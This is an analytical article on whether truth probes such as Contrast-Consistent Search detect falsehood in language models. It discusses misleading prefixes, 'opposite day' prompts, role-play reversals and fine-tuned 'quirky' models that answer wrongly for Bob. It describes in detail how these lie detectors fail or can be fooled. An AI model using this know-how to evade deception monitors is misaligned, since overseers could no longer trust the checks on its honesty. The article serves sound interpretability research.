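With the Ask Prefix, the right-hand side is 0.70 × 0.72, or about 50 points, while the accuracies differ by 53. On clean text, the right-hand side is about half a point in favour of CCS, but CCS is four points less accurate. Rounding doesn't quite explain either mismatch. They probably arise because the researchers calculated every metric for each dataset and then averaged the results, so a dataset with few disagreements counts as much towards the 51% as one with many. Accuracies and disagreement rates don't have this problem, and together they determine how the questions divide.

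| Percentage of questions | Clean text | Ask Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 71 | 18.5 |
| Only CCS right | 10 | 61.5 |
| Only the output right | 14 | 8.5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 11.5 |

Over all questions, CCS was right in about 42% of the disagreements on clean text and 88% of those with the prompt. The original paper's averages only loosely bounded the share of questions where CCS alone was right. Here that share rose from about 10% to more than 60%, which is far stronger evidence that the probe's answers can differ from the model's output.

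Nandi and colleagues conclude that CCS can serve as a falsehood detector for UnifiedQA, with a disagreement as the alarm. That seems too optimistic. On clean text the alarm would sound on 24% of answers, and most of those answers would be right. The alarm does better with the Ask Prefix largely because 73% of the answers are wrong to begin with. It catches 84% of the wrong answers with the prompt and 67% without it, but it also flags 31% of the right answers with the prompt, compared with 16% without. Someone who didn't already know whether the model was giving false answers could not tell what an alarm meant. (Someone who did know could reverse every output and be right 73% of the time without a probe.)

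The other prompts also lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy, but by less. Under each of the three misleading prompts, UnifiedQA's answers were right at most 55% of the time, while CCS was right at least 67% of the time. The researchers left the Correct Prefix out of this comparison because it pushes the model towards the right answer.

### Where the probes failed too

In every model except GPT-J, which was excluded, at least one prompt lowered the accuracy of the answers by more than 25%, to below 50%. The accuracy of the probes generally fell too, but by less, and it tended to stay above chance. The supervised probes did better than CCS. CCS was most stable in UnifiedQA and T5, the two models in which Burns and colleagues had used encoder states and in which the original prefix had affected CCS least.

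DeBERTa had the worst result. When the prompt named the wrong answer first, accuracy fell below 31% for all methods, including the supervised probe, which had learned from correct labels and was the best method available. A score that far below 50% means that the hidden states still held the information and the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones, but it now put most of the wrong answers on its "true" side.

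The researchers must also have kept the orientation from the clean text, because CCS scored below 50%. The original experiment's scoring rule would have given the same probe at least 69%, so DeBERTa is an actual case of the reversal that this rule could hide.

Naming an answer could have this effect because a probe trained on clean film reviews learns to detect whether the final word fits the text before it, and the added sentence makes the wrong word fit better. After "One of the following choices is 'negative'", only a text that ends with "negative" repeats the answer named in the prompt. The classifier that supplied DeBERTa's own answers in the original experiment could be misled in the same way. If "all methods" includes the 100 random probes, the effect must have been very broad, since these probes would have to classify the clean questions slightly better than chance and the altered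 ones worse than chance.

### What "correct" means when the prompt asks for a wrong answer

Nandi and colleagues always scored answers against the original dataset's labels, regardless of the prompt. If the prompt is "What is the incorrect answer?", followed by a glowing film review and the question whether its sentiment is positive or negative, a model that replies "negative" has followed the prompt but is marked wrong. UnifiedQA's 27% accuracy therefore means that it followed the prompt 73% of the time. Calling those answers falsehoods is a stretch, because a person who gives a wrong answer on request is not lying.

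The right reply to the added question is "negative", so the completed text is true exactly when the label is false. A probe that detected whether the text as a whole is true should therefore have reversed its judgments and scored about 19% against the original labels, but this one scored 80%. In UnifiedQA, the probe seems to have found the narrower property of whether the label fits the review, regardless of what the prompt asks about it. However, the prompt still contains the original question, to which "positive" is the right answer, so it isn't entirely clear which text counts as true.

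The narrower feature might be more useful for detecting deception. Someone who wants to know how a model judges a review doesn't want the answer to change because the model was told to misreport its judgment. But then the researchers could have counted either outcome as a success. If the probe had followed the instruction, they could have said that it tracked the truth of the completed text.

The Incorrect Prefix is a cleaner test because it doesn't request a wrong answer. The sentence it adds is true, since the wrong answer is one of the choices. A model that picks that answer has made an ordinary mistake, and the added sentence shouldn't affect a truth probe. DeBERTa failed this test completely, but UnifiedQA passed, with CCS at least 67% accurate and the model's own answers at most 55% accurate.

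### Whether the probe ignores the added text

To explain the robustness of CCS, Nandi and colleagues suggest that the probe picks out the part of the hidden state that most resembles what it saw in training, and so ignores the added sentence while the model does not. Taken literally this can't be right, because a linear probe never receives the sentence. It receives one vector, which the model computed from the whole text. If the added sentence changes the hidden states of a contrast pair by $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$ after normalization, the gap between the two scores (before the sigmoid) changes by

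$$\theta^\top(\delta^+ - \delta^-)$$

The prediction flips only if this outweighs the original gap. The hypothesis is therefore about the model, namely that the sentence affects both halves about equally along the probe's direction.

This is plausible for the Ask prompts, which add the same words to both halves of every pair. Those words could change the hidden states a great deal without changing the gap. The Incorrect Prefix names a word that only one half repeats, so it should change the gap much more, which fits the DeBERTa result. Comparing the hidden states with and without the added sentence would settle the question, and the researchers propose this as future work. If they used UnifiedQA's encoder states, a simpler explanation is that the encoder may represent whether a label fits a review much as before, while the request for a wrong answer changes the decoder's output.

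Tests on other models give little support to the idea that probes ignore extra text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of probe on Llama 2 and OLMo models, including CCS and a variant of it. They measured how far a preceding sentence moved the probe's estimate that a second sentence was true. With probes trained on Llama-2-7b without preceding sentences, an unrelated sentence, or one with its letters replaced by random characters, typically moved the estimate about as far as a relevant sentence did. When they trained the probes on text that included relevant preceding sentences, the effect of scrambled or unrelated text usually fell to between a half and four fifths of the relevant sentence's effect. Irrelevant text therefore shifts the model's activations along the direction a probe uses, although the probe can still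 be accurate despite these shifts.

Even a correct, harmless example in the prompt can change the results. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) studied a related tool, a classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether the model knows the answer to a question. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier's prediction stayed the same on only 56% to 63% of questions after one simple solved example was added to the prompt.

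### Partly false examples and Llama-3.1-8B

None of the four prompts contains wrongly answered questions, which made up the entire original prefix. Bao, Zhang and colleagues came closer to that design in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), using supervised probes. They trained four kinds of probe on hidden states from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. The training data were short statements labelled true or false on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements.

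They then tested the probes on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects. Each question appeared once with the correct answer and once with an incorrect one. The prompt contained either no solved examples, five correct ones, or two correct ones followed by three incorrect ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 if every true item scores higher than every false one, and 0 if every false item scores higher than every true one.

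Examples generally improved the probes' AUROC, and the partly false set had an effect "near identical" to that of the correct set. Bao and colleagues give these scores only in plots. They conclude that the probes respond to the truth of the final question and answer, and that the earlier examples serve as context. Examples also mostly helped on SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages, where one or two of the three examples were incorrect, and on BoolQ, where there was a single correct or incorrect example.

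This is a better control than the original experiment had, because the true and false examples share their format, subject matter and length. The probes were also trained on plain statements, so they couldn't have adapted to the prompts. But the study doesn't report how the false examples affected Llama's own answers, so it can't show that the probes remained accurate when the model was misled. The three false examples may have had little effect, as the four or five did in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. The test was also easier because it used layer 12 of 32, which is before the middle of the network. In GPT-J, Halawi and colleagues found that correct and false demonstrations have similar effects until about the middle. Bao and colleagues note that their result agrees with this finding.

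The probes' accuracy was also limited to begin with, so it had less room to fall. On trivia questions with 20 examples in the prompt, 55.3% of the answers sampled from Llama were correct. The best probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. So it accepted about 93% of the correct answers, but also nearly two thirds of the incorrect ones.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made sure that their false examples worked. Their prompt is a game with simple questions about numbers, such as whether 7 is prime, in which a wrong answer earns a point and a right one earns nothing. In the example they print, 14 of the 16 earlier answers are wrong. The false answer to the next question was the more likely one in all 100 test questions. A probe trained on plain true and false statements still had an AUROC of 0.982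 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.956 in Gemma 3 27B, but only 0.592 in Gemma 4 31B. A version trained on the same statements in chat format scored 1.000, 0.836 and 0.999, so the weak result in Gemma 4 was not due to missing information.

Every round of the game, including the last, states the true answer before the model replies. A probe could therefore score highly by detecting whether the reply matches that statement, even if the model never judged the question itself. The high scores may thus be a weaker modern counterpart to the UnifiedQA result than they look.

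The Ask prompts had confounded truth with obedience, and the same study includes a test that separates them. In one example, the system prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the candidate replies to "What is 7+6?" are the right number in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4. The plain-statement probe scored 0.070, so it almost always ranked the wrong answer in the required format above the right answer in the other format. Asking for the incorrect answer could easily reverse the rankings of probes like these. Adding questions with instructions to answer falsely to the training data, while keeping the correct labels, raised the AUROC to 1.000 in Llama.

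Keeping a probe fixed instead of retraining it doesn't always make the test harder. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared fixed and retrained probes using 14 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive a rival but not an ally. Probes retrained on the honest conversations for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the deceptive ones. A single probe from a separate reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Both kinds of probe could score perfectly on honest conversations, so those scores didn't show which probes would fail on deceptive ones.

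### Role-play and long conversations

A model playing a character may say false things for many turns, which is closer to sustained deception than a block of seven absurd answers. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, using either a system prompt or up to 32 biographical questions and answers. They then scored statements now known to be false that the figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. Both methods changed what the model said but barely changed a truth probe's scores. Under the system prompts, however, the probe consistently rated falsehoods the figure would have believed as less false than ones the figure would have rejected.

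In that experiment, the statements came from the user, not from the model in character. Von Klinski and colleagues collected models' own answers as 15 characters, including flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and placed both these answers and truthful ones after the same character prompt. The chat-format probe had an AUROC of 0.885 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.668 in Gemma 3 and 0.215 in Gemma 4. How well a truth probe works during role-play thus depends heavily on the model, as did its robustness to the prompts of 2022 and 2023.

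The direction that separates true from false can change with context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between the directions found with and without an accompanying passage, in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The angle was consistently larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. In three of the four models, contradictory passages also made the angle grow again in the later layers.

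Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the clearest reversals in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and added two questions with false answers, one of which placed all Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The model's accuracy on basic factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A supervised probe trained without this prompt also scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The opposite happened in UnifiedQA when the prompt asked for incorrect answers.

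Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, so they trained a new one that also had to be right on "opposite day" prompts. The new probe still reversed on some questions during longer conversations. In one, the model appears to promote the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. By the end, the model's accuracy on questions about chakras had fallen from 77.8% to 0%, and the probe had also reversed on those questions, though it still worked on general facts. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect. The researchers think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and they don't interpret this as a change in its beliefs.

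No one appears to have published a rerun of the original seven-question prefix on a current model. The closest test is in the same study, where Lampinen and colleagues trained CCS 100 times on Gemma 3 and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of general factual questions correctly with no conversation in the prompt. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and often even on the general ones. Gemma itself still answered 95% of the general questions correctly after both conversations, so CCS was often less accurate on them than the model's own output.

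## Whether the feature the probe finds is truth

A probe can stay accurate under misleading prompts and still detect something other than truth. CCS looks for any feature that takes opposite values in the two halves of a contrast pair. Several features could meet this condition and also match the right answers in the ten original datasets: whether the text is true, whether the model believes it, whether most people would accept it, or whether the answer fits the passage before it.

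### Probes that work across tasks

The case that the probe finds truth starts with how well CCS probes transfer to new tasks. Burns and colleagues included transfer tests between datasets with different answer words, such as "yes" and "no" in one and "positive" and "negative" in the other. They did this to rule out that a probe merely learns a quirk of one dataset, such as which of two labels is more often correct. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, no worse than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The researchers speculate that right and wrong answers differ most clearly in the hidden states when the task is easy.

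A single probe can also work across many datasets. One trained on all ten together averaged 71.5% accuracy. Joint training raised accuracy from 82.1% to 84.8% in UnifiedQA and from 77.6% to 84.8% in T0, but lowered it by 2.0 points in RoBERTa and 1.4 points in DeBERTa. Roger also found no significant loss from joint training and concluded that CCS finds some property that the datasets share.

That property need not be truth. People can easily judge the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news item, and the labels mostly agree with those judgments. On nearly all the test questions, the true answer is therefore also the one a typical person would give, and a probe for either would transfer equally well. If Burns and colleagues chose the orientation separately for each test set, as their general rule implies, a probe could also put true answers on one side for film reviews and on the other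 for RTE, and still be counted as transferring successfully.

Accuracy also compares the probe with the labels, not with what the model believes. Suppose the model's beliefs are right on a share $k$ of the questions, and the probe reports the belief correctly on a share $m$. If these errors are independent, the probe's accuracy is

$$km + (1-k)(1-m)$$

CCS has an accuracy of 83.8% on UnifiedQA with the prefix. This could come from a perfect probe of a model that is right 83.8% of the time, a probe that misreports 16.2% of the beliefs of a model that is always right, or a probe and a model that are each right about 91% of the time. Swapping $k$ and $m$ leaves the formula unchanged, so accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

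### Random and perpendicular probes

Roger measured the accuracy of untrained CCS probes, whose weights are random. On some of the easier datasets they averaged 75%. Choosing the better orientation explains only a little of this, because it would raise the expected accuracy of a probe unrelated to the answers from 50% to about 52% on 400 test questions.

Random probes can only do this well if the difference between right and wrong answers dominates the hidden states. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much. Take the differences between the two normalized hidden states of each contrast pair, and suppose that right and wrong answers separate them along one direction, which contains a share $v$ of their total variance. If the remaining variation is bell-shaped and spread over many directions, random probes scored in their better orientation have an average accuracy of

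$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{v}$$

An average of 75% corresponds to $v = 0.5$, so half the variation would lie along the right-versus-wrong direction. With $v = 0.1$, the average would be only 60%.

In a comment on Roger's post, Burns took the result as further evidence that accurate directions can be salient, meaning they stand out in the hidden states. Burns also objected to Roger's summary that CCS beats random probes, but "not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. The objection is fair, and Burns doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Still, future claims for CCS should use random probes as their baseline instead of 50% accuracy, and Burns agreed.

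Roger also tested whether CCS finds the only accurate direction. In each of 20 rounds, Roger trained a probe that had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, an idea that came from Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI. For probes trained on all the datasets UnifiedQA handles well, accuracy was 92% in the first round and 91% in the second, and it fell only slightly over all 20. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features, and that it might be hard to determine which of them corresponds to the model's beliefs.

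Burns replied that the paper never claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and that many directions may classify the texts the same way. In Roger's own toy example in the comments, every true text sits at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate classifies perfectly and the coordinates are all perpendicular, yet there is only one distinction to find. In UnifiedQA, two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of the questions, even if they never make the same error. So Burns is probably right that the probes are nearly equivalent on these datasets. But they may still disagree on questions where truth and common opinion differ, which are the questions that matter for identifying beliefs.

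Roger also removed a single direction from the hidden states, the one joining the average true text to the average false text. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. Burns saw this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. But another commenter built artificial data with two separate dimensions that each predicted the answer, and removing the corresponding direction made linear classification fail there too. The drop in accuracy may therefore be mostly a result of linear algebra, and not a sign of a single feature.

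### How much the contrast pairs do by themselves

Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that methods without the CCS loss do nearly as well as CCS. Such methods should do clearly worse if the loss identifies truth through the logic of negation. The top principal component (TPC) of the contrast-pair differences reaches about 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy, which suggests that most of this accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. A stricter comparison counts only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. In the revised figures, TPC is 20.1 points above 50% and CCS is 21.2 points above, so TPC still achieves 95% of CCS's gain.

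TPC does not ignore consistency, however. Let $a$ and $b$ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction, both with mean zero after normalization. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains, the variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a-b) = E[a^2] + E[b^2] - 2E[ab]$$

The first two terms are large when the positions are extreme, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two halves of a pair fall on opposite sides of zero, which is consistency. Looking for high variance in these differences therefore rewards much the same properties as the CCS loss.

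The loss can matter more in other set-ups. In Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem found that TPC and CCS scored nearly the same on the answer token. On the full stop after it, TPC fell to 56%, 51% and 53% on three datasets where the median CCS probe scored 92%, 98% and 93%. Emmons's point therefore holds for the original experiment, which nearly always used the answer token, but not for every use of CCS.

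All the training sets were also balanced, which made conditions favourable for the contrast pairs. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that imbalance can make CCS fail. Normalization is a likely reason. If the first answer were right for every question, truth would shift every "first answer" text in the same direction, and subtracting the mean would remove that shift. If it were right for 90% of questions, only 36% of the variance due to truth would remain, compared with a balanced set. Another feature that splits the questions evenly would keep all of its variance, and the probe could easily find that feature instead.

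### Any property of a question can reach zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the logic of negation cannot identify truth. Let $f$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, with the value 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains the letter "z". Now take a probe with these outputs:

$$p^+ = f, \qquad p^- = 1 - f$$

The consistency loss is zero because the outputs add up to one. The confidence loss is zero because one of them is always zero. The prediction, the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, is simply $f$. This probe therefore minimizes the CCS loss perfectly while sorting questions by the letter "z". A second theorem shows that any probe, including one with a loss above zero, has a counterpart with the same loss that sorts the questions in any other way one likes. (It uses the repaired loss, which doesn't favour low outputs.)

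These theorems concern the loss and do not show that a linear probe could produce such outputs, or that training would find them. A probe with enough weights could produce them, at least on the training questions. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, and 600 contrast pairs in a single wording supply only 1,200 vectors. Unless those vectors are linearly dependent in some unusual way, a linear probe can sort the 600 questions into any two groups with a loss close to zero. Burns and colleagues usually trained on about nine wordings at once, which makes this much harder. An arbitrary sorting would also do no better than chance on new questions, unlike CCS. The accuracy of CCS must therefore come from which features are easiest to find in the hidden states, and whether the feature it finds is truth is an empirical question.

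### Random words and a character's opinion

To test whether CCS finds truth, Farquhar and colleagues gave it another feature that was easy to detect. They took IMDB film reviews and added "Banana" after the proposed answer for a random half of the questions and "Shed" for the other half, using the same word in both texts of a contrast pair. They trained 50 CCS probes from different starting weights on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word 100% of the time.

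A model could produce this result by representing the combination of the added word and the proposed answer, which differs between the two halves of a pair. The added word alone should cancel out, since it appears in both halves. The next table compares a probe for the combination with a probe for truth.

| What the probe detects | Question | Output for "positive" | Output for "negative" | Loss |
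|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer fits the review | Favourable review | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the answer fits the review | Unfavourable review | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combination of answer and added word | Review with "Banana" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combination of answer and added word | Review with "Shed" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Normalization doesn't remove either feature, because each averages to one half over the texts that end in "positive" and over those that end in "negative". Truth is a combination of the review's sentiment and the proposed answer, so nothing in the formal definition of CCS favors it over the combination of "Banana" and the proposed answer.

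*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B. CCS scored 53% on sentiment and TPC 51%, while a supervised probe scored 94%, so the hidden states still contained the right answers. Grouping the contrast pairs by their most prominent shared features and normalizing each group separately raised CCS to 77% and TPC to 81%. This method helps with distractions like the random words, but according to the paper, it does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge the model simulates.

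Real datasets rarely contain random words, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that included an opinion. After each review, they added a statement that a character called Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. Since her opinion was random, a probe that tracked it perfectly would get the sentiment right half the time. Unlike with the random words, the CCS probes did not split into two groups. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and in T5-11B, the model from which UnifiedQA's developers started. Flan-T5-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further on instructions, needed about five mentions. Farquhar and colleagues did not test UnifiedQA, which may be similarly resistant because of its own further training.

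The experiment has a weakness as a test of truth. Its prompt describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then asks "What do you think?" before the completion "I think it is positive". If the speaker is one of the people who copy Alice, that completion is true whenever it matches her opinion, regardless of the review's actual sentiment. The probe may also not represent anyone's opinion, since Farquhar and colleagues note that it could simply detect whether the text repeats "positive" or "negative" or contains both words. Neither objection does much to defend CCS, because someone who wanted the sentiment of the reviews would still get the wrong answers.

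A subtler version of the prompt showed three solved examples in which Alice chose wrong topics for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it did not give her view of the test question. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then predicted her wrong answers for company texts but stayed fairly accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods remained accurate on both. This finding is less secure than the one with explicit opinions because it did not appear in Flan-T5-XXL, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* could not replicate it on three other models.

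### Why the misleading prefix is an easier test

The prefix of 2022 is the same for every question, while Alice's explicit opinion changes from one question to the next. This matters because CCS can only use a feature that varies. Suppose the difference between the two halves of pair $i$ is

$$c_i = t_i\,u + g_i\,w + \text{noise}$$

where $t_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on which answer is right, $g_i$ is +1 or −1 for the rival feature, and the vectors $u$ and $w$ determine how strongly the hidden states encode each. After normalization, the rival contributes a variance of

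$$\lVert w \rVert^2\,(1 - \bar g^2)$$

with $\bar g$ the average of $g_i$. Alice's opinion is positive half the time, so $\bar g = 0$ and the rival keeps its full strength. If it is stronger than truth, an unsupervised method will tend to find it. With a feature that is the same for every question, $\bar g$ is 1 or −1 and the variance is zero, because normalization removes any shift that all questions share.

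A method that always finds the most prominent feature, whatever it is, could pass the misleading-prefix test. On ordinary film reviews, that feature is whether the answer fits the review, and the seven absurd trivia answers in the prefix don't add a feature prominent enough to replace it. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the probe finds a truth feature than the same result would be with opinions inserted at random.

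A fixed text can still create a feature that competes with truth if it suggests a rule that affects only some questions, as the examples about companies did. The seven trivia answers suggest no such rule. To make the original test harder, researchers could put the prefix before a random half of the questions and normalize all of them together. Only some questions would then have a context that calls for wrong answers, and a feature that combines this difference with the proposed answer could compete with truth.

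### Models trained to answer wrongly for "Bob"

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used fine-tuning to create a gap between a model's knowledge and its output. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob counts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. With this training, unlike with the prefix, the false answers are consistent and their source is known.

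In the main test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and then applied them to Bob's hard ones. They fixed the orientation on Alice's questions, so a reversal would have lowered the score. They measured AUROC and reported how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53}$$

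The value 0.53 comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and 0.87 from one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The next table gives the averages and the AUROC values that the formula implies.

| Method | Training questions | Share of gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% | 0.71 |
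| TPC | Alice's easy ones | 54% | 0.71 |
| TPC | All | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS | All | 15% | 0.58 |

The unsupervised probes recovered over half of the gap even when the model's output was systematically false. They also rarely tracked the false output, whereas supervised probes in late layers sometimes did. This supports the idea behind CCS better than the misleading-prefix experiment does, because these models had been shown to be able to give the right answers and had learned when to withhold them.

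The last two rows are less encouraging. CCS needs no labels, so in principle it can train directly on the questions where nobody trusts the model's answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained it this way, the share that CCS recovered fell from 54% to 15%, even though they used correct labels from the test setting to choose the orientation. They conclude that CCS and TPC "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". They don't establish the cause, but rival features would explain the drop. Alice's questions all share one name, while the full set mixes her questions with Bob's, so both the name and Bob's wrong answers vary from question to question.

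Even the good results don't fully establish that the probe finds truth rather than a character's opinion. The models learned to give right answers exactly when Alice was present, so a feature for "what Alice would say" would pass the same test as a feature for truth.

### What Burns said the paper does not show

Burns never presented the paper as settling whether CCS finds a model's beliefs. According to Burns, it does not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. Burns also said it does not show that future models will represent truth in a simple way when humans don't know the answer, or that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge or catch a model that is actively deceptive. Burns did not consider the method ready for real applications.

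The distinction between a model's beliefs and human opinion matters most for interpreting the UnifiedQA result. Burns guessed that models at the time represented roughly what a human would say is true, and had no separate beliefs of their own. If so, the probe that scored 83.8% in UnifiedQA was tracking the answer an ordinary reader would give.

Burns hoped that more capable models would represent only a few truth-like features, including their own view, so that researchers could find them all and then pick out the right one with a little extra information. Roger thought the perpendicular probes made this harder, since even choosing among simple combinations of 20 directions takes at least 20 bits. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few such features. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people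 believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the model's own.
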